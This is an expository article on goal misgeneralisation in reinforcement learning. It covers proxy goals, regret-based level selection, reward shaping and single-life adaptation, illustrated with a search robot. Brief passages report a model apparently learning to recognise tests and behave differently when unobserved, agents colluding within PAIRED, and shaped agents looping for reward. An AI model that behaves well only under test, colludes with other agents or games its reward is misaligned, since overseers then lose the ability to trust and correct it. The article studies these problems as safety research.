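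Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost any practical task needs varied training and complicated environments contain many things that tend to accompany success. But meeting them doesn't guarantee a wrong goal, since a robot that learned to find casualties would also have scored perfectly. Langosco and colleagues therefore think the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias, and they give two reasons why it may favour the proxy.

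An agent may learn a proxy instead of the intended goal because the proxy relies on simpler features. A room next to an exit sign probably looks much the same in every building, while a casualty may be lying under a blanket or behind a desk. The maze experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* support the idea that some features influence an agent more than others. Of the colours and shapes in the target objects, the cross shape influenced the agents' later choices most and black influenced them least, although both were equally reliable signs of reward when the target was a black cross.

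The same experiments suggest how learning one feature can limit the learning of another. When an agent trained on two targets in turn that shared a feature, it came to value the shared feature more. It valued the second target's new feature much less than it would have if the targets had shared nothing. This is plausibly because the agent was already getting most of the reward by following the shared feature, which left little pressure to learn the new one. Reversing the order of the targets could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

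A simple model can predict these effects. The study represents each agent by a few numbers for how much it values particular features, and adjusts these step by step in the direction that would have earned more reward in training. The model predicted the choices of real agents well, including agents trained in ways it had not been fitted to. So the reward may leave the goal undetermined while the rest of the training process makes some goals much more likely than others. How far this extends beyond small mazes with coloured shapes is unknown.

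The other reason is that a proxy may give more frequent feedback. For this, Langosco and colleagues draw on *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), which looks for the reward function that would make a limited agent most successful by a separate measure. One of its agents was a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only from the same square. Whenever the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. Success was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

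| What the bird's reward depended on | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.09 |
| Nothing, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| Mostly doing things it had not done recently, and a little on eating | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did worst, even though its reward matched the measure of success exactly. It planned with a learned model that treated the bird's current view as the full state of the world. The model therefore predicted food where the bird had eaten before, and the bird got stuck. A reward for novelty kept the bird moving between corridors, where it found worms.

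The experiment is good evidence that a proxy can be a better training signal for an agent with limited abilities. It is weaker evidence that an agent trained on the true reward will adopt a proxy on its own, because the researchers searched for the best reward function and gave it to the bird. Langosco and colleagues support this second claim with an analogy to evolution, which selected for having descendants and produced people who care more about food and love. In the search robot, the closest equivalent to these built-in rewards is probably the critic, whose estimates turn one rare reward into guidance at every step. If the critic learns to give high estimates near the exit, as the CoinRun critic did near the end wall, the robot gets frequent feedback about the wrong thing.

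### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues precisely define the role of the training situations. They call each layout a level, so each mock building is a level, and so is the ruin. Their definitions compare the best policies for the proxy goal with the best policies for the intended goal.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Training on such a level can never discourage the proxy, because a policy that pursues it perfectly still earns the highest possible return under the intended goal. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the highest possible return under the intended goal by more than C. Training on such a level can discourage the proxy, but won't necessarily.

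Moving the casualty doesn't always make a building distinguishing. If the casualty lies in the only corridor leading to the exit room, a robot heading for that room will reach the casualty as quickly as possible anyway. If two equally short corridors lead to the exit room and the casualty lies in one of them, the building is distinguishing, but a robot that happens to prefer the casualty's corridor will still collect its reward every time. It gets a sign that something is wrong only if it takes the other corridor.

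A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift is a change in how common C-distinguishing levels are. They make up a proportion α (alpha) of training levels and a larger proportion β (beta) of deployment levels. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because a policy that pursues the wrong goal then loses almost no reward in training but almost all of it in deployment.

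### How a wrong goal can pass training

Training doesn't usually find the best possible policy. It stops when the results are good enough or the budget runs out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues represent this with a tolerance ε (epsilon) and suppose that training may produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. They also scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 1 is that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π with all of the following properties:

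- average training return of π ≥ best possible training return − ε
- π is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment
- average deployment return of π < best possible deployment return − βC

Both returns are measured under the intended goal. The proof constructs such a policy. On each distinguishing level, it follows a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than C, which exists by the definition of a distinguishing level. On every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal policy. In training, it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, it loses more than C on a proportion β of levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

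Suppose the search team has improved its training, so that in 1% of the mock buildings the casualty is far from the exit. Ignoring discounting, the robot scores 1 for a building where it reaches the casualty and 0 otherwise. A robot that always goes to the exit room succeeds in the other 99%, so it averages 0.99, only 0.01 below the best possible score. If the team stops training once a robot is within 0.02 of the best possible score, it will accept this robot. Now suppose that in 90% of real collapsed buildings the casualty is far from the exit, and the robot scores 0 in each of them. Its average falls to 0.1, which is 0.9 below the best possible score. Because the robot has only one attempt, it has a 90% chance of not finding the casualty.

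The wrong robot can even score higher in training. A robot that looks for casualties but gets stuck in two of every hundred buildings averages 0.98, slightly less than the robot that ignores casualties, so a team that chose by score would send the wrong one.

If no training building is distinguishing, as in the team's original mock buildings, α is 0 and the theorem holds even for ε = 0. A policy that is perfect in training could then still send the robot to the wrong room in the ruin. Longer or better optimisation can help only if pursuing the proxy reduces reward in some training buildings.

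The theorem shows that a bad outcome is possible, not that it is likely. A robot that reliably finds casualties also comes within 0.02 of the optimum, and the proof gives no reason to expect one robot rather than the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out inductive bias. The policy they construct can also observe which level it is in and behave differently in each, so it needn't resemble anything a neural network would learn.

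The theorem does not guarantee safety when α > ε, either. If 3% of the training buildings are distinguishing and the tolerance is still 0.02, a robot that always goes to the exit room no longer passes. But a robot that finds the casualty in a third of the distinguishing buildings and goes to the exit room in the rest loses only 0.02, so it passes. If the real ruins mostly resemble the buildings where it fails, it will do almost as badly as the robot that always goes to the exit room.

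In experiments, agents have learned a proxy even when some training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in the usual way, on levels drawn at random from a fixed mixture. In the maze with cheese in the corner and in keys and chests, agents kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, about 1% was enough to teach the right goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement with 2%.

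When distinguishing levels make up several per cent of training, an agent that ignores the cheese on most of them misses several per cent of the reward. Ordinary training can evidently stop that far from the optimum. But the theorem does not explain why the dish is so much easier to unlearn than the corner, which again suggests a role for inductive bias. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried minimax regret, which concentrates training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return.

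### Is sparsity itself to blame?

None of these definitions mentions how often the reward arrives. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density as the proportion of possible state transitions that bring more than the usual reward, which is typically zero. The search robot's reward has a very low density, but that density doesn't determine whether another goal would be rewarded on exactly the same transitions. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* also argues that sparsity alone does not reliably indicate how difficult a task is.

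A dense reward can be just as ambiguous. Suppose the team penalises the robot at every step by its distance from the casualty. In the original mock buildings, the casualty is always in the exit room, so a penalty for distance from the casualty's usual spot in that room would be the same at every step of every run. The robot would get far more feedback, and probably learn faster, but it would have no evidence about which of the two distances matters.

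A sparse reward can also be quite unambiguous. In CoinRun, scattering the coins during training was enough to change what the agents pursued, although the reward was just as sparse.

The opposite experiment would keep the levels fixed, vary only the density of the reward, and measure which goal the agents learned. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. Several studies come close, but they measure how well agents perform:

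- *SA-VLA* (2026) compares sparse and dense rewards for fine-tuning a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. With dense rewards, training was faster and smoother, and the robot coped better when the spatial arrangement changed.
- *Wonder Wins Ways* (2025) tests groups of agents in settings with sparse rewards. Those that had trained on dense rewards did worse there than those that had trained on sparse ones, with every algorithm in the comparison.
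- *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) starts training with sparse rewards and later switches to dense ones. In a cross-shaped maze, these agents reached the goal in fewer steps than agents with other reward schedules, including when the goal was in a position they had not seen in training.

The results conflict on which reward density is better, which is unsurprising because the tasks differ so much. More importantly, a success rate doesn't show whether an agent failed because of a wrong goal or a lack of skill. The goal positions in *From Sparse to Dense* come closest to testing what the agents were pursuing, but a shorter path could reflect better navigation as easily as a better goal. *MDP Playground* (2019), a set of simple test environments, could be used for a direct experiment because it has a switch that makes the reward for the same task denser, though its purpose is to study how algorithms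 learn.

The case against sparse rewards currently rests on two indirect effects. Sparse rewards are harder to learn from, so training may stop further from the optimum, and a larger gap ε is consistent with more wrong goals. They may also encourage an agent to rely on a denser proxy, as Langosco and colleagues suggest. Both effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured either separately from the choice of training levels.

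### What reward shaping can and cannot change

The usual response to a sparse reward is shaping, which means adding smaller rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that never changes which policies are best. The designer first gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher in more promising states. For moving from s to s′, the agent then receives a bonus of

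F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

with γ the discount factor from before. The reason this is safe becomes clear when the bonuses are added up over a whole run:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so these cancel and the total depends only on where the agent started. Suppose the robot starts at the front door, four rooms from the casualty, the potential is minus the number of rooms still to go, and γ is 0.9. If the robot goes straight to the casualty, one room per step, its bonuses are 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which come to 4 after discounting. If it stays at the front door for ever, it receives 0.4 at each step, which also comes to 4 after discounting. Only the original reward for reaching the casualty makes the return from going there higher than the return from staying.

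Shaping of this kind therefore can't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. Neither Ng and colleagues nor Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this, but it follows from their combined results. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Shaping doesn't change which policies are best for the intended goal, so a policy that is best for the proxy still does as well as possible on the intended goal there. Shaping also adds the same amount to every policy's return from a given starting state, so the robot in the worked example that always goes to the exit room still forfeits 0.01 in training and 0.9 in the ruins.

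However, shaping can change which policy an agent has found by the time training stops. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several common algorithms, potential-based bonuses have the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different value estimates. Good initial estimates can greatly reduce the practice needed. If 1% of the mock buildings are distinguishing and shaping brings training to within 0.005 of the optimum, the robot that always goes to the exit room no longer passes. If no building is distinguishing, that robot still passes, however fast the agent learns. The different initial estimates might still push the agent towards one goal or the other, but it is unclear which.

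Bonuses without this form can also change the task. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every move and gains 100 at its destination. If a designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction, going forward earns 2 and going back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. With no discounting and no time limit, it earns more by repeating this for ever than by arriving. A potential-based bonus would also take away 3 for every move back, so the same loop would lose 2. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards its goal but not punished for driving away, circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

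An apparently harmless bonus can have the same result. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a bicycle that earns extra reward for staying upright and may go in circles if turning towards its destination risks a fall. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) avoids the problem in its own dense reward by making all intermediate rewards negative, so that no stopping place is more attractive than the goal. The bicycle's reward encourages circling, so it is misspecified by the definitions used here. But a bonus can also coincide with the intended goal throughout training and diverge from it later, which gives the agent another proxy to learn.

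Designers may still have good reasons to change the task. Singh and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping could not have helped the bird that got stuck, because the bird's limitations prevented it from following the best policy. It needed a lasting reward for exploring. In another of their experiments, an agent could get food only by opening a closed box and eating at the next step. The best reward function included a small incentive to open boxes, and the agent ate more as a result. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents often didn't stop to eat.

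## Can training be changed so that the right goal is learned?

If the training levels can't distinguish two goals, the obvious remedy is to add levels that do. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun training levels helped greatly, and that larger shares helped further.

Moving the rewarded object only a little may not be enough to teach the right goal. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner of their maze and enlarged that region from one experiment to the next. Mice trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but unless the region was quite large, they still used the cheese's usual location as a guide. Similarly, a search team that sometimes moves the casualty to the room next door might teach its robot to go to that end of the building.

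In the experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels in two environments and 1% in the maze with the dish. These figures are not a guide to other tasks, because the figure for the dish depended on details such as the length of training and how the maze was presented to the agent. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped going for the dish when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps made little difference. The agent received the maze as a stack of grids, and the researchers had marked the dish in six of them and the cheese in only one, to make the dish more prominent. When they marked the dish only once, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels.

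The timing of this variety may also matter. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that early training had a lasting influence. This suggests including levels that distinguish the right goal from alternatives from the start, instead of adding them later as a correction, although the study did not test this.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

A team that doesn't know which proxy its robot has learned can't easily pick out the buildings that would expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose finding them through regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of what was possible:

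regret of π in level θ = highest possible return in θ − return of π in θ

Both returns are measured under the intended goal. If the robot parks in the exit room while the casualty lies elsewhere, it scores 0 where it could have scored 1 (ignoring discounting), so its regret is 1. If rubble has sealed the casualty in, the robot also scores 0, but its regret is 0 because no other policy could have done better.

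During training, a second program, called the adversary, selects the mixture of levels on which the current policy has the highest average regret. The agent trains on those levels, which lowers its regret there, and the adversary then looks for new ones. The aim is to find the policy with the lowest expected regret on its worst possible mixture of levels, an objective called minimax expected regret.

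Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Theorem 2 concerns any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable. In deployment, the average return of such a policy is within ε of the best possible, whatever mixture of levels it meets. The proof has three steps:

1. The deployment mixture is one that the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret there is no higher than its worst-case regret.
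2. By assumption, its worst-case regret is at most ε above the smallest achievable.
3. The smallest achievable is 0, because a policy that can observe the whole level can act optimally in every one.

This argument does not depend on the share of distinguishing levels in the original training mixture. A robot that always goes to the exit room could pass ordinary training because it fails in so few of the mock buildings, but the adversary can choose to send it only to those buildings, where its regret is 1.

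The same test is very hard to pass even for a robot with the right goal. One that looks for casualties but gets stuck in two of every hundred buildings fails, because the adversary can choose those two. In ordinary training the tolerance limits the average loss, but here it limits the loss in every building. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best under every possible mixture must pass this test. The theorem therefore describes exactly what a fully robust policy would achieve, but it does not show whether training can find one.

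The adversary has to maximise regret rather than look for levels where the agent scores badly. When the researchers had it look for low scores instead, it filled its collection with impossible levels. In most versions of the experiment with cheese in the corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the collected levels, compared with about 18% of ordinary ones. Agents trained this way did badly everywhere, including on levels that ordinarily trained agents handle easily.

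A search robot also can't see through walls. If the casualty may be in either wing of a building, no robot can always search the correct wing first, so some regret is unavoidable and the last step of the proof fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker version for such cases. If the unavoidable regret is 0.3 in the worst mixture of buildings and 0 in the real ruins, a policy can pass the test and still lose up to 0.3 + ε in the ruins. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) describes how learning stagnates once the agent has reached this limit on all levels, because the adversary keeps choosing levels where no improvement is possible, even though the agent could still improve on others. The paper proposes a refined objective to avoid this.

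### Level replay and level editing

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical approximations of the adversary. Both keep the 4,096 levels on which the agent's regret seems highest and train the agent only on those.

- Level replay (robust prioritised level replay, or PLR) draws new levels from the original training mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret. It can only repeat levels that have already turned up.
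- Level editing (ACCEL) does the same, but also makes altered copies of levels from the collection and keeps the copies with high regret. In the main experiments, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse, but could not move the cheese. Editing could therefore multiply distinguishing levels but not invent the first one.

To estimate regret, the researchers needed the highest possible return in each level. Their practical estimate was the highest return the agent had achieved on that level during training. They also calculated the exact value by solving the level with a separate algorithm, which for keys and chests meant checking 21,600 orders of collecting items. Designers rarely have such an algorithm for a real task, so the exact calculation shows what a much better estimate might achieve.

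In most cases, both methods trained on distinguishing levels far more often than the original mixture would have, and their agents learned the right goal where ordinary training failed. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every combination of method and regret estimate succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed 10%. Level editing with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Replay with the practical estimate was the least robust combination overall. The methods increased computing time in the two cheese environments from about 40 minutes per run to about 80.

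When the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels, neither method could help in its standard form. The researchers then allowed edits that moved the cheese to a random position or changed the numbers of keys and chests. With these edits, level editing filled its collection with distinguishing levels, even though it had started with none. This is probably the most useful result for the search team, because nobody has to suspect that the robot is heading for the exit room, as long as the simulator can put the casualty somewhere else.

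The researchers tested agents on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with more advanced methods coped with more positions, but even after successful training, some agents did badly at particular positions. A good average score can hide these failures, and a robot with only one attempt may be sent to a place where it does badly.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

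Keys and chests was the exception to these results. Level editing with the practical estimate did worse there than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance. If it has never done so, its best past return is well below what is possible, and the estimate makes its regret look small. The adversary then does not choose the levels that the agent most needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the flexibility of editing was a disadvantage because the biased estimates misled it more than they misled replay. The estimate seems to be the cause, since editing worked well in the same environment with exact regret.

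The problem could be worse for an agent like the search robot. If it has never reached the casualty in a particular mock building, its best past return and current return are both 0, so its estimated regret is also 0, as it would be if the casualty were sealed in. Because the reward is sparse, a run that ends one metre short of the casualty earns the same return as one that ends at the front door.

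Researchers have since worked on better ways to score levels, though mainly to make agents more capable. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an argument that regret estimates become noisy under sparse rewards and correlate poorly with how often agents succeed. As an alternative, it considers scoring levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. Learnability is highest at p = 0.5, so training concentrates on levels that the agent solves about half the time.

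Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, studied mazes with a key and a locked door. In most randomly generated mazes the agent can reach the goal without the key, and the few where it needs the key are the hardest to learn. Regret estimates based on the best past return tend to miss these mazes, because such estimates require at least one successful run. Mead and colleagues instead use the critic's estimates, comparing the best outcome estimated at any point over a stretch of steps with the outcome estimated at the end. A large drop suggests that the agent wasted a good opportunity.

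Level replay did extremely poorly in these mazes with the older estimates and much better with the new one, while training by learnability did poorly. When the researchers enlarged the mazes from 13 squares across to 17 and 21, replay did much worse than a program that builds each maze as the agent explores it, evidently because random generation produces too few useful levels in large environments. However, that program needs about four times as much training time as replay or editing.

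A critic-based estimate might also help expose a wrong goal. If the robot's critic predicts a reward in the exit room and the run ends without one, the resulting drop could mark that building for more practice. This is only a conjecture, because Mead and colleagues measured whether agents could solve mazes, not which goal they had learned.

These methods may also fail to correct a wrong goal. To avoid wasting practice on impossible levels, the new estimate scores any level the agent has never solved as zero. Learnability is also zero there, since p = 0, and so is regret based on the best past return when the only reward comes on completion. If a robot has firmly learned to go to the exit room, the buildings it has never solved include the ones that would correct it. The mice in the cheese experiments presumably came across misplaced cheese by accident often enough for the adversary to detect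 it, but a robot in a large building might not reach its intended goal by accident often enough.

One way round this is to train a second agent and see whether it can solve levels that the first can't. PAIRED, a 2020 method, estimates regret as the difference between the two agents' returns and rewards a level designer for making that difference large. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes the method in a discussion of agents that learned to collude. The designer was supposed to test both agents fairly but had an incentive to help the second one succeed. In the search team's case, a second robot trained in the same buildings might also learn the same proxy. Both robots would then go to the exit room, and the difference between their returns would be zero.

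### Novelty that nobody foresaw

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that distinguishing levels can occur in training and that the reward is correct when they do, but not that anyone can recognise these levels or knows the proxy goal in advance.

Without the first assumption, choosing levels more cleverly does not help, because an adversary restricted to levels that don't distinguish the goal from the proxy would find no regret in a robot that pursued the proxy perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this case may need a different approach, such as letting the agent ask an expert.

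How much protection remains depends on the kind of novelty. If the simulator can vary the walls, the entrance and the casualty's position independently, Theorem 2 covers every combination of these, including many that the team never imagined. But suppose the casualty is the only long, soft object on the floor in every simulated building. The robot could learn to look for long, soft objects, and no arrangement of walls and casualties would reveal the error. If the real ruin contains a rolled-up carpet, the robot may stop there. To prevent this, the team would have had to think of carpets, or at least of objects that resemble people, when it built the simulator.

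Training can sometimes help a little in situations it didn't include. In one experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese only within a limited region around its usual corner in the distinguishing levels, then tested with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Ordinary training failed for every region size, but the regret-based methods succeeded in some cases. This is encouraging for situations where the casualty is further from the exit than in any practice run. It is much weaker evidence about carpets, because the test only extended a kind of variation that training already contained.

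The assumption about the reward creates a different risk. A reward that is right in ordinary buildings may be wrong in strange ones, for example if the simulator also rewards the robot for reaching the casualty by bringing the ceiling down on them. An adversary that searches for high regret will tend to choose such a building whenever the robot behaves sensibly and scores less than it could. Training would then teach the robot to exploit the error more thoroughly than if the building had appeared only rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels and look for behaviour that is safe despite the uncertainty.

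The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes a similar extension of training for language models. The added training would cover rare, high-stakes decisions, such as whether to evade human control, in many different contexts. A commenter objected that Anthropic appeared to have done much the same with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model became better at recognising when it was being tested. If so, a model can learn from this training to recognise artificial scenarios, and might then behave well in situations that look like tests and differently elsewhere. More varied and realistic scenarios might reduce the problem, but the participants reached no agreement on whether they would be enough.

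### Correcting the goal without new rewards

Two earlier studies tried to correct an agent without any reward from the environment in the new situations. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) first trained an agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any information about reward. An algorithm compared images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two hypotheses about the reward, which amounted to "get the coin" and "go to the right".

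The researchers used the hypotheses in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of both. For another agent, a person looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and chose the right one, which is a single bit of information. That agent then practised for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. In tests on 50,000 further levels, the agents collected the coin this often:

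| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among three moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Prudent, using both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| One hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The method improved results, but even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so others would find it hard to check the result or build on it. More importantly for a single attempt, the agent had to explore levels of the new kind before the test. The search robot would need pictures from similar ruins, and its hypotheses would have to include the correct goal. The advantage of the prudent version is that nobody has to choose among the hypotheses. A robot could follow it by checking both the exit room and anywhere it detects a casualty, as long as it has time for both and neither visit prevents the other.

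In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used a language model to supervise a maze agent's training. They paused training two-thirds of the way through and showed GPT-4 Turbo some of the agent's runs, written out as text. In 80% of queries, its responses identified that the agent couldn't tell the cheese from its usual location. The researchers then put the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and had GPT-4 choose the run it preferred from each of about 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to reward the agent for the rest of training, which took place in the original mazes.

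With seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training, the agent found misplaced cheese more often than an ordinarily trained one. With three others, it did about equally well. The method helped most at an intermediate size. It didn't help when the cheese was always in the corner, because the new reward model's penalty for going to the corner when the cheese wasn't there never applied. Even with better feedback, training still needed levels in which the two goals lead to different places.

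GPT-4 solved only 10% of the mazes, and none that needed more than three moves, but it judged correctly in 77% of cases whether a given path reached the cheese. So a supervisor may be useful without being able to do the task. The researchers admit that training directly in the new mazes would be simpler, and they designed their method for cases where the reward there is unavailable or the training environment can't be changed.

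The language model's suggestions may be more useful than its preferences. In one answer, GPT-4 listed eight ways the mouse might fail in new settings, including changes in the walls, different starting points and "fake cheeses" that might confuse it. A list like this could prompt the search team to put a rolled-up carpet in the simulator. Nait El Barj and Sautory acted only on the suggestion to move the cheese, so their experiment doesn't show whether the other suggestions would have exposed further wrong goals.

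## How can an agent finish a task in one attempt without resets?

The ruin may contain something that none of the mock buildings did, however varied they are. The robot then has to adapt during its only attempt. Chen and colleagues named this setting single-life reinforcement learning, defined it precisely and proposed a method for it. The method draws an agent back towards familiar situations to which its critic assigns high value, so the agent's behaviour depends on the values the critic has learned.

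### One run instead of an average

The definition uses two Markov decision processes, a source environment where the agent gained its experience and a target environment where it makes its one attempt. For the search robot, these are the mock buildings and the ruin. The two environments share possible states, actions, a reward function and a discount factor, but the target has something new, such as different dynamics or starting states. The agent has prior data, which are steps recorded in the source environment. In the target, it tries to maximise the return of a single trial, which may have no time limit.

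The goal of ordinary training is a policy with a high average return, so a failure in an early episode doesn't matter if the final policy is good. When the agent has only one attempt, the mistakes it makes while adapting count too. Even if it finishes the task, discounting reduces the reward for each extra step those mistakes cause.

Chen and colleagues assume that the reward function is the same in both environments. This can hold even if the casualty has moved, as long as the state includes the casualty's location. But the assumption concerns only the reward that the environment gives, so it can also hold when the robot has learned to head for the exit room. The definition therefore doesn't exclude goal misgeneralisation.

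They also assume that the agent can escape every state except success, so it can always recover from a mistake without help. In one of their simulations, they modified a running robot so that it could get up after flipping over, though with difficulty. This assumption may not hold in a real ruin, where a robot could fall into a lift shaft and be unable to get out, whatever learning method it used.

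### Why fine-tuning drifts

Fine-tuning the trained policy and critic during the attempt often fails. Chen and colleagues explain that the critic learned its value estimates from states in the source environment, and these estimates can be badly wrong elsewhere. If the critic overestimates the value of some unfamiliar states, the policy will steer the agent towards them.

When the reward is sparse, the agent can take a long time to correct such an error. Suppose the robot wanders into a flooded cellar where the critic wrongly estimates every state at 0.8. There is no reward, γ is 0.99 and the learning rate is 0.1. By the temporal difference rule, one visit changes the estimate to

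0.8 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8) = 0.7992

The robot could spend a very long time in the cellar before its estimates fell low enough to make it leave. Neither a reset nor the reward brings it back to places where its estimates are reliable.

Plots of individual runs show this drift in two simulated tasks, where fine-tuned agents left the area covered by their prior data and did not get back. In a third task, Chen and colleagues show a simulated cheetah getting stuck at hurdles that were not in its training.

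### Q-weighted adversarial learning

One remedy is to give the agent an extra reward for visiting states that resemble its prior data, especially the best states in that data. This builds on adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's. The harder the two are to tell apart, the more reward the agent earns.

Ordinary imitation has two drawbacks here. It assumes that the recorded behaviour is expert, whereas prior data may include a lot of fumbling. It also treats all of an expert's steps as equally worth copying, so a search robot would have as much reason to return to the front door as to the casualty. Chen and colleagues therefore weight the recorded states by the critic's estimates. They call the method Q-weighted adversarial learning, or QWALE, after Q(s, a), the return the critic expects if the agent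 takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. It works as follows:

1. Before the attempt, freeze a copy of the critic from training and rescale its values to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Let the agent take one action, and record what happens.
3. Update the discriminator, whose output q(s) is the estimated probability that state s comes from the prior data and not from the current attempt. In this update, each prior state has weight exp(Q(s, a) − b), where b is the critic's value for the agent's latest state.
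4. Replace the reward r(s) with r′(s) = r(s) − log(1 − q(s)).
5. Update the actor and the working copy of the critic with this new reward, using both old and new experience. Return to step 2 unless the task is complete.

Step 4 adds a positive bonus because 1 − q(s) is less than 1, so its logarithm is negative and subtracting it increases the total. The bonus is about 2.3 for a state to which the discriminator assigns a 90% probability of being from the prior data, 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 10%.

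The weights in step 3 make the bonus favour progress. A prior state has a weight above 1 if the critic assigns it a higher value than the agent's present state, and below 1 if the value is lower. As the agent progresses, b rises, so the weights of states that used to count as an improvement fall.

For a perfectly trained discriminator, a short calculation gives the size of the bonus:

bonus = log(1 + w × p/o)

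Here w is the state's weight, p is how common the state is in the prior data, and o is how common it is in the current attempt. The bonus is therefore highest for valuable states that are common in the prior data but that the agent has rarely visited in this attempt. It shrinks if the agent stays in one place.

The weights come from a standard problem in control theory: earning as much reward as possible while staying close to the recorded behaviour. The exact solution uses exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which favours actions that are better than usual for the state they are taken in. Chen and colleagues replace V(s) with the single number b, so their weights depend instead on how states compare with one another. The method therefore draws the agent towards states to which the critic assigns high values.

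### Results in four simulated tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the method in four simulated tasks, each with something new in the target environment. In the tabletop task, a gripper has to carry a mug from a new starting position to a marked spot. In the point-mass task, a dot has to cross a plane in a strong new wind. In the other two, a cheetah has to run past ten hurdles, and a kitchen robot has to close both a microwave and a cabinet after practising with only one of them open at a time.

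The prior data came from the last 50,000 steps of ordinary training, which the researchers stopped before the policy was optimal. Each method had ten runs per task with different random seeds, and a run counted as a failure if it did not succeed within 200,000 steps.

| Task | Reward | QWALE | Imitation without weights | Fine-tuning | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Sparse | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
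| Point mass | Sparse | 8 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Cheetah | Dense | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Kitchen | Dense | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The numbers are successes out of 10. Imitation without weights uses a discriminator that sees only the state, as QWALE's does.

With only ten runs each, 9 successes against 7 is weak evidence of a difference. Across all four tasks, however, QWALE succeeded in 35 of 40 runs and fine-tuning in 19, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. Adding a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states to fine-tuning lowered its total to 15, so the agents needed direction more than exploration. Without learning during the attempt, the trained policy succeeded in only 5 runs.

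In the two tasks with sparse rewards, agents that learned from scratch succeeded more often than agents fine-tuned after prior training, by a wide margin in the wind. Chen and colleagues conclude that some shifts are large enough to make prior training counterproductive. The comparison doesn't show that sparse rewards caused the difference, because both tasks are also simple enough to solve without prior training.

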